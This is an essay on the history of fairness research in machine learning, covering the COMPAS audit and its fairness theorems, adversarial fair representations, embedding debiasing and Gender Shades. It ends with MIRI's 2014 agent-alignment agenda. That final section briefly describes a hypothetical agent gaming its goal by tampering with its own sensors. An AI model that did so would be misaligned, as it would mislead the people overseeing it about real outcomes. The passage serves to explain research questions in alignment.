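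The day closed with a panel. According to mathbabe's *FATML and next Saturday’s Eric Garner protest* (2014), its members were O'Neil herself; Rayid Ghani, who ran a data science fellowship at the University of Chicago; and Foster Provost, a professor at New York University. Ghani discussed how transparent to make a system he was building to alert teachers to students who might drop out. Provost had an algorithm for explaining the decisions of complicated models. In his example, a model had predicted from a person's Facebook "likes" that the person was gay, and the algorithm listed the likes that had contributed most. The panel and the audience also argued about whether lenders should have to publish their credit-scoring models.

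### Deep learning on the same floor

FAT/ML was one of 18 workshops that Friday. Another was "Deep Learning and Representation Learning", whose organisers included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, both prominent researchers in the field. The NIPS book lists the two workshops at the same hours on the same floor of the Montreal convention centre. At a third workshop, according to the schedule in NIPS's *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics* (2014), Ian Goodfellow spoke about generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations of real data and a second is trained to distinguish the two.

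None of the FAT/ML talks that O'Neil described was about neural networks, though she missed the first two talks and part of Wallach's, so her account does not quite rule one out. Felten and Kroll's record would have worked with almost any algorithm, perhaps including a neural network, and Provost's method also treated the model as a black box, but neither was research on neural networks. The clearest link to neural networks was the organisers' second question, since a network with 60 million weights is a good example of a flexible classifier that is hard to interpret.

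The fairness researchers who met in Montreal almost certainly knew about deep learning, but they mostly worked on other things. The same was true of researchers at MIRI, which published a research agenda about future agents that month.

### From workshop to conference

The community grew quickly. In July 2015, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, listed Friedler, Wallach and Venkatasubramanian on a closing panel, probably that of the second FAT/ML workshop (ICML, 2015). Other researchers started workshops on fairness in recommender systems, on ethics in language processing and on the transparency of data and algorithms.

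These workshops and FAT/ML led to the first FAT* conference in February 2018. The press release on the ACM FAccT website announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Barocas was the general chair, Friedler co-chaired the programme committee and Sweeney was one of the two keynote speakers. One best-paper award went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other to a case study of a deployed risk-prediction tool that helped child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about possible abuse.

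## The audit of COMPAS, a deployed risk score, 2016

Sweeney and the AdFisher researchers could show that Google's software treated people differently, but they couldn't check whether its predictions were right, because only Google knew who had clicked. A score that predicts crime is easier to check, since arrests are public record in much of the United States. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of one such score, COMPAS. The debate that followed probably did more than any other case to expand fairness research.

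### What COMPAS scored and how a court used it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that the company Northpointe first developed in 1998. Staff at a jail, court or probation office fill in a questionnaire using a person's criminal file and an interview. The software then produces needs scales, which describe problems such as unemployment or drug use, and risk scales. The general risk scale predicts whether the person will commit any new offence within two years, and a separate scale covers violent offences.

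Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a reference sample of other offenders, as Northpointe explained in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). A score of 8 means that about 70% of the sample looked less risky, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe typically labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its correctional officers in 2012, and judges there began to see the scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis, a defendant, challenged this practice, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on his case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report put him at high risk on all three COMPAS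 charts, but it included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge gave them as one reason for ruling out probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that a prediction about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the score improperly took sex into account. The judge answered that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. While the Supreme Court was considering the appeal, ProPublica published its findings.

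### ProPublica's audit

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to April 2016. When they checked 400 cases at random, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

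The reporters counted a person as reoffending if a new arrest followed within two years, the same period that Northpointe used. They left out traffic tickets and some minor local offences. After they removed people whose follow-up was too short, 7,214 remained, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
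|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score. For black defendants it was 45% (805 out of 1,795), nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica also reported that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so.

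Critics thought the cut-off was too low because it counted medium scores as predictions of crime. But when the reporters counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a more serious problem, which raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the predictive values in the table are too high.

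The outcome measure is also open to question, because it counts new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the black people counted as reoffenders in the table behaved no differently from white people who were not arrested. Reanalysing the Broward records cannot show how large this effect is, because they contain only the offences the authorities knew about.

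The audit had effects outside research. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because other factors independently supported it, and let judges keep considering COMPAS scores. But it required written warnings about the tool's limitations, and its ruling cited the Broward investigation, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. By 2018 more than 100 legal, civil rights and watchdog organisations had signed a statement of concern about risk assessment, according to *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law article that credits ProPublica with starting the public debate.

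### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both races. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended (the positive predictive values in the table). A judge can therefore read a medium or high score in nearly the same way whatever the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. They found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often, a property called calibration.

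ProPublica and Northpointe used the same records and did not disagree about the arithmetic, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been scored as higher risk, while Northpointe measured how many of the people scored as higher risk had reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general produce equal rates for both groups on both measures.

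Her proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. As shares of the whole group, the correct alarms are p × (1 − FNR) and the false alarms are (1 − p) × FPR. Among all alarms, correct and false ones occur in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so the false alarms equal the correct ones times (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by 1 − p gives:

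FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR.

In an invented example, a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, and since 60% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, an FPR of 40%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The score flags 120 of them and 80 of the 800 others, an FPR of 10%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the same rules apply to both.

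In ProPublica's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their FPR would have been 27% by the formula, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Northpointe could have avoided such a gap only by giving up equal predictive value or accepting an even larger gap in the false negative rates.

The gap can still cause harm despite the proof. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone with a high score the longer of two penalties. The expected difference in penalty between black and white defendants who would not reoffend is then the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the penalties. If the penalties were 6 and 18 months and the cut-off was ProPublica's, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of (0.45 − 0.23) × 12 months, or more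 than two and a half months, longer than their white counterparts. If a high score instead led to help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gap would favour black defendants. She warned that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so passing a statistical test cannot prove that a score is fair.

### A theorem about any score

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They set three conditions:

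- Calibration: of the people in each group who score 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance among reoffenders: those in one group have the same average score as those in the other.
- Balance among people who do not reoffend: again, the average score is the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone perfectly.

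To see why, let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p × (1 − x + y). Under the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

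Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing COMPAS with a neural network or a panel of judges would not have removed the conflict.

### Equality of opportunity

No score can meet every condition, so somebody has to choose among them. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro argued for a condition on errors. (Moritz Hardt had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop.) They rejected equal acceptance rates partly because that rule can forbid even a perfect predictor. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a lender who knew exactly who would repay could not lend to all of those people and nobody else, because the two groups' acceptance rates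 would differ.

Under equality of opportunity, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. If a lender's 50% cut-off accepts 80 of every 100 men who would repay but only 60 of every 100 such women, the lender can lower the cut-off for women until it also accepts 80. This will usually mean more loans to women who default. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in that, because the lender bears the losses from poor predictions and can collect better data. Equalised odds, a stricter version, also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would default.

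Their case study used FICO credit scores, but the condition also applies to the Broward data. The good outcome there is release, so equality of opportunity requires equal false positive rates, one of the two equalities ProPublica had looked for. The county could achieve this by raising the cut-off for black defendants. A medium or high label would then be stronger evidence of risk for a black defendant than for a white one, which would violate Northpointe's condition.

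The method requires only each person's score, group and outcome, so anyone could apply it to a simple formula, or to a neural network without knowing how the network worked.

### What kind of model COMPAS was

Northpointe kept its weights secret but published the form of its formula for violent reoffending:

risk = −w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (problems with work and education) + w₅ × (history of breaking supervision rules)

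This formula has the same form as the lender's but uses different variables. The guide describes the general risk scale as a linear equation too, and compares the scoring to how car insurers set premiums.

Age strongly affects the score. In one of the guide's examples, a man of 51 scores only 3 out of 10 for violent risk despite five earlier arrests for violent or weapons offences. The first came at 33, and he has a clean record under supervision. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would score 8.

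Some outsiders doubted that the published formula was complete. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, plotted the lowest raw score at each age in the Broward data. The points would lie on a straight line if COMPAS used age as the guide describes, but the general score seemed to fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to about 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. Only Northpointe could confirm this, and the estimate assumes the data include someone with the lowest possible risk at most ages.

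The bend matters for ProPublica's regression, in which black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average, so if the regression adjusted poorly for age, an effect of age could look like an effect of race. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

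A formula that adds up separate contributions from age and a few other scales is not a neural network, even if it is nonlinear. Rudin and colleagues observed that COMPAS, though famous in debates about machine learning, was a product of years of sociological research and not a modern machine-learning method. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe built the scale for pretrial release from the records of 2,831 felony defendants, mostly released under supervision in one Michigan county. AlexNet's training set was hundreds of times larger.

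### Two facts about a defendant

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A linear model they fitted to only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 features.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) objected that the risk score had six inputs and that most of the 137 items served the needs scales. The company was right that 137 was misleading, but six is too low, because some inputs are themselves scales built from several answers. According to its guide, the general risk scale uses 25 items. equivant also suspected that the two-fact model had been tested on the same people used to fit it, which would make it look more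 accurate than it was. That is a serious risk for a model with thousands of weights, but a small one when two or three weights are fitted to thousands of defendants.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*. On the Broward data, their participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and their own logistic regression 68%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55% of ProPublica's sample. The algorithms beat the human participants in three other datasets, so the finding about untrained people does not hold everywhere, though the finding about simple models looks more robust.

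Fairness researchers had now studied a deployed system as closely as outsiders could, and their work had produced lasting theorems, a court's warning labels and a dataset that many later papers used as a benchmark. They did not need to train or examine a neural network for any of this, because COMPAS was a short formula, a shorter one performed as well, and the theorems held for any model. This is strong evidence that studying deployed systems was not enough, by itself, to bring researchers to deep learning.

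## Fairness research reaches neural networks, 2015–2018

Some fairness researchers were training deep networks before ProPublica published its audit of COMPAS. Two groups released papers in November 2015, six months before the audit and about three years after AlexNet's win. Like Zemel's group in 2013, both looked for a way to describe people that hides their sex or race but keeps what a lender or a hospital needs to know. They tested their methods on public datasets, not on any system in use.

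### Training against an adversary

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained four neural networks together. The encoder turns each person's record into a new list of numbers, the representation. The other three networks use only the representation: the decoder reconstructs the original record, the predictor estimates the outcome (such as whether the person will repay a loan), and the adversary predicts a protected attribute, such as the person's sex. If a capable adversary does no better than chance, the representation contains little information about sex.

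Suppose a lender's encoder starts by passing on years in the present job almost unchanged. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The computer takes a batch of people whose sex it knows and adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its guesses. The adversary soon learns to guess "woman" when the number is low.
2. The computer leaves the adversary alone and adjusts the other three networks. It traces the adversary's guesses back through the layers to find which of the encoder's weights gave the person's sex away, and changes them to make the guesses worse. The same step reduces the decoder's and the predictor's errors.

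In the next round the adversary may start using another clue, such as part-time hours, and the computer adjusts the encoder to blur that one too, so nobody has to list the clues in advance.

Edwards and Storkey combined these aims in one formula:

L = α × C + β × D + γ × E

C is the decoder's error and E is the predictor's. D is the adversary's success, measured as the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct sex. D is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the adversary always gives the correct sex 80%, and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if it can do no better than 50%. The first step raises L by raising D, and the second lowers L. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each aim. Without C and E, the encoder could defeat every adversary by giving everybody the same description, which would be useless to the lender.

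Hiding sex from every adversary also limits how differently anyone using the representation later can treat men and women. Suppose a lender uses it to accept 60% of men and 40% of women. If there are as many women as men, guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected would be right 60% of the time, so the lender's classifier is itself a successful adversary. Edwards and Storkey proved that the gap in a classifier's acceptance rates can't exceed the gap that the best possible adversary of the same kind would find.

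Training may produce an adversary much weaker than the best possible one. A representation that defeats a weak adversary may still reveal the bias to a strong one, as *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) points out. Training is also unstable. The encoder gets only a faint signal about how to improve when the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one when the adversary is too poor.

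Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the 2013 prototype method on the Adult dataset and on about 100,000 American hospital records. The hospital task was to predict whether a patient would return, and the protected attribute was whether the patient was white. They scored each method by its accuracy minus t times the gap in acceptance rates, for values of t from 0 to 3. The networks scored better at every t on both datasets, usually by more than chance would explain. The networks were small, with one to three hidden layers of at most 100 units each.

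A second experiment better shows what neural networks added. Edwards and Storkey took 10,168 photographs of faces and printed text across half of the training images. One network, the adversary, learned to classify images as having text or not, and another learned to repaint them so that the adversary could not distinguish the two groups. The repainting network produced plausible faces, although its training data never included the same photograph with and without text. Prototypes could hardly have done this, because they would have rebuilt every face as a blend of a few template faces.

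Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, did not use an adversary. They gave the decoder each person's protected attribute directly, so the representation did not need to contain it. They also penalized any statistical difference between the two groups' representations. The penalty covers the whole distribution, because two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if every man scores 0.5 while half of the women score 0 and half score 1, the averages match but anyone's sex can be determined from their score.

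They tested the result by training two new classifiers to recover the protected attribute. On Adult, the older prototype method had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in acceptance rates, but the more powerful of the two classifiers could still recover the attribute from the descriptions that method produced. The new method hid the attribute better. The prototypes could therefore be good enough for a lender that uses a simple formula, but unsafe to give to a company that might use a stronger classifier.

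Later work combined the adversarial method with the fairness definitions that followed the COMPAS audit. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) linked different objectives for the adversary to equal acceptance rates, equalised odds and equality of opportunity. For instance, an adversary trained only on people who repaid their loans pushes the encoder to treat men and women alike within that group, as equality of opportunity requires.

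### Earlier candidates

November 2015 is a fairly secure date for the first fairness research on deep networks, but some earlier work comes close. Louizos and colleagues, two of whom (Zemel and Swersky) had helped to invent the 2013 prototype method, described that method as "neural network based". But they also criticised it for being unable to use the kind of representation that neural networks learn, so their description is a weak reason to move the date back two years.

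By December 2014, the month of the first FAT/ML workshop, Li, Swersky and Zemel had already trained neural networks with the same kind of statistical penalty in *Learning unbiased features* (2014). Louizos and colleagues borrowed a test from them, in which a program has to recognise 38 people's faces lit from different directions. The "bias" in that test is lighting, not sex or race, so the paper looks more like a source of the technique than fairness research.

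In late October 2015, the historian Ben Schmidt published *Rejecting the gender binary*, a blog post about a word2vec model he had trained on some 14 million student reviews of teachers. Schmidt (2015) removed the difference between "he" and "she", and between "man" and "woman", from the numbers representing each word. "Guy" had been the 1,826th closest word to "she" and became about the sixth. He then looked for pairs of words that differed mainly in gender, and found that "genius" matched "goddess" and "surgeon" matched "nurse". Schmidt wanted to learn how students write about men and women, not to correct software. His post is probably the earliest of these works to remove gender from a neural network's output, but it came from outside the fairness community and the network was shallow.

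Edwards and Storkey's review of earlier fair classifiers supports the later date. It lists naive Bayes, logistic regression, support vector machines (another non-neural method) and the prototypes. The only deep network it lists is the one Louizos and colleagues were developing at the same time.

The techniques came from deep learning. Edwards and Storkey drew on the generative adversarial networks that Ian Goodfellow had presented at NIPS in 2014. Their direct inspiration was a method for making a network work on data from a new source by hiding from it which source each case came from. Max Welling, one of Louizos's co-authors, had co-invented the variational autoencoder, the type of network their method extends. Deep learning seems to have entered fairness research through people who already knew the techniques and saw a new use for them.

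### Gender in word embeddings

Word2vec assigns each word a list of numbers, called a word embedding. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title, as well as "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

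A single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender, partly because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and found the direction that accounted for most of the differences. A word's position along this direction measures how strongly the embedding associates it with women or men. When they used only she–he, the occupations most associated with women were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those most associated with men were maestro, skipper and protégé.

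To remove the association from a word that ought to be neutral, they set its position along the gender direction to zero. In an invented example with two numbers for each word instead of 300, let the first number be gender. "She" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity of two words:

- "nurse" and "she": 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
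- "nurse" and "he": 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

Setting the first number of "nurse" to zero and rescaling the list to its original length gives (0, 1). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 to both "she" and "he".

Words like "queen" have to keep their gender, so somebody must decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They admitted that the choice is partly subjective. They also made neutral words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". This removed some useful distinctions, such as the fact that people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. A gentler version of the method kept such distinctions but removed less bias.

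To test the method, they had a program generate 150 analogies from the pair she–he and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed, so the embedding seemed as useful as before.

Older definitions of fairness were hard to apply to embeddings, which make no decisions about people. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore had to use a hypothetical example of harm, in which a search for computer science students ranks John's web page above Mary's even though the pages differ only in the name. But other researchers had already used embeddings to improve web search and to read job applicants' CVs, so this work was closer to practice than experiments on the Adult dataset.

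Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a more general test in *Science* in 2017, adapted from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that can uncover associations people do not report. One version takes women's names such as Amy and Lisa, men's names such as John and Paul, a list of family words and a list of career words. It measures how much closer the women's names are to the family words than the men's names are, then shuffles the names to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. Embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced the biases that psychologists had found in people, according to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018).

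Caliskan and colleagues also found that the gender associations of occupations matched real employment figures. They concluded that texts contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", a phrase that *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes. Because these associations are accurate, it is debatable whether to remove them. An embedding that puts "nurse" near "she" reflects the fact that most nurses are women. A historian might want to keep that association, but a program that ranks job applicants could use it to perpetuate the imbalance. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that such associations may sometimes be useful, but recommended using the corrected embedding by default because the original could amplify stereotypes.

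Word2vec is a borderline case of deep learning. It is a shallow neural network, so research on it is not by itself research on a deep network, but engineers commonly used embeddings as a component of deep networks, for example to judge whether a review was favourable. Bolukbasi and colleagues downloaded the finished embeddings and worked on them with geometry, without running the network. They found much the same bias in GloVe, which derives its embeddings from counts of how often words occur together, so the bias does not depend on the way word2vec learns.

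### What the correction left behind

The correction was less complete than the crowd workers' ratings indicated. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition. They used a program to sort the corrected versions into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

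They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time on the corrected embedding and 98.25% on the original. A different method, which trained a new embedding with most of the gender information confined to one removable number, did worse, with the classifier still right 96.53% of the time.

This is because the correction barely changes how most words relate to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier that screens CVs could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words over another without using any explicitly gendered word. The lender who deletes the sex column but keeps years in the same job has the same problem.

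Gonen and Goldberg's classifier served the same purpose as Edwards and Storkey's adversary, but it was used only after the correction was finished. Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured and removed bias along a single direction, so their measure could not detect bias that remained in other directions. An adversary with access to all 300 numbers during training would probably have found some of it. Other researchers applied an adversary to word embeddings in 2018, but they also defined bias along a single direction. Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for that method but did not test it.

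### Gender Shades

At the first FAT* conference, in February 2018, fairness researchers Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) presented *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial products that included deep networks. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female.

Existing collections of faces were unsuitable for the test because most of the people in them had light skin: 79.6% in one that the US government had released and 86.2% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have relatively high proportions of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter and the three darker types. They ran the portraits through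 the products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its other results fit only if they are the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a company could have presented as good enough for everyone. Separate figures for women and for people with darker skin would also have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors.

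The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor images could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the 437 South Africans, who included both lighter and darker people and whose portraits were of consistent quality. The pattern remained, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Skin colour may be only part of the cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not disclose.

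According to the companies' documentation, the IBM and Face++ services used deep learning. Microsoft mentioned only "advanced statistical algorithms", but its service probably used a deep network too, since such networks dominated image recognition by 2017. The evidence for the other two services is enough to count *Gender Shades* as work on deep learning, even though the researchers could see only the services' outputs.

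Earlier studies had tested face software for such differences. As Buolamwini and Gebru recount, researchers reported in 2012 that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, black people and young adults. In 2015 a US government institute found that nine programs were worse at classifying women's faces than men's. Buolamwini and Gebru added an audit of skin type and sex in combination.

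This audit tested deep networks because its subject was face classification. A formula using two facts about a defendant can predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does, but no short formula can classify a face from its pixels. By early 2017, anyone who audited face software was likely to be auditing neural networks, even if they had no interest in deep learning. But the first fairness papers on deep networks had appeared about a year and a half before Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests.

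### Neural networks' share of fairness research

First dates do not show how common such work became. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 articles on fairness from seven large conferences and more than twenty workshops between 2014 and June 2021. They counted which datasets the articles used:

| Dataset | Articles | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | Table of people |
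| COMPAS | 81 | Table of people |
| German Credit | 35 | Table of people |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | Table of places |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | Table of people |
| Law School | 17 | Table of people |
| CelebA | 16 | Photographs of faces |
| MovieLens | 14 | Film ratings |
| Credit Card Default | 11 | Table of people |

Adult appeared in 21% of the articles and CelebA in about 3%. CelebA was the only image dataset among the nine that ten or more articles used. Most of the field's experiments evidently still used data on which deep learning had little advantage.

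The share of work on neural networks was higher than 3%, however, because the survey counts datasets, not models. Edwards and Storkey trained deep networks on the Adult dataset, as did Louizos and colleagues. Fabris and colleagues also left out ready-made word embeddings, such as the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected. They selected articles by searching titles for terms such as "fair", "bias" and "discriminat". "Censoring Representations with an Adversary", one of the two papers that brought deep networks into the field, has none of their terms in its title, so the search would have missed it.

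The survey also casts doubt on some of the experiments. Many researchers, including Louizos and colleagues, have used German Credit to study discrimination by sex. But Fabris and colleagues point to documentation, which most of these researchers overlooked, showing that nobody can reliably work out a person's sex from that dataset. A deep network that hides sex in German Credit may therefore be hiding a variable that was never properly recorded.

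Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of the papers from FAccT's first four years as science and engineering. The other 39%, or about 87 papers, belonged only to law, the humanities, the social sciences or the arts, where few researchers train or test neural networks. Unless many of those 87 papers were exceptions, no more than about 61% of FAccT papers trained or tested neural networks, and the popularity of the Adult and COMPAS datasets suggests that the share was well below that.

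## MIRI's 2014 research agenda on future agents

AI risk researchers at MIRI in California announced a list of mathematical problems on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014), eleven days after fairness researchers held their first workshop in Montreal. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described research on superintelligence that they thought people could usefully do before anyone knew how to build it. The agenda does not mention neural networks or deep learning, although AlexNet had appeared in 2012 and DeepMind's first Atari player in 2013.

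### Six problems

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wanted an agent that reliably pursues its goals, accepts correction and has goals that are good for people. Most of the problems in their agenda concern reliability, beginning with how an agent should model the world. In a standard theory from 1964, the agent sits outside the world, receives information about it one bit at a time and predicts the next bit. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, and nobody had worked out what ideal prediction would mean for such an agent.

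Goals make this harder. An agent whose score depends on what it observes could score well by tampering with its own sensors, so the goal has to refer to the world itself. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the programmers define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it will have to work out which parts of that description correspond to atoms.

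Another problem is how to define a good decision. For example, an agent might have to choose whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself or betray it. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal seems to gain the agent a point whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it betrays. A theory that recommends cooperation has to explain what would happen if a program made a choice it doesn't actually make, and which other programs would then behave differently too. Soares and Fallenstein asked, for instance, what to conclude about an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

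Ordinary probability theory also assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from the facts it has. A person can know every part of a complicated machine with two exits and still not know which exit a ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. An agent that makes plans is nearly always in this position, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of how it should assign probabilities then.

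The agent might also build a more capable successor, or rewrite itself. It can't check in advance everything the successor would do, because a successor whose every action it could predict would not be more capable, so it would need general grounds for trusting it. Mathematicians showed in the 1930s that a formal system that proves its own reasoning sound ends up contradicting itself. The agent therefore can't consistently argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a successor that reasons the same way must be sound too.

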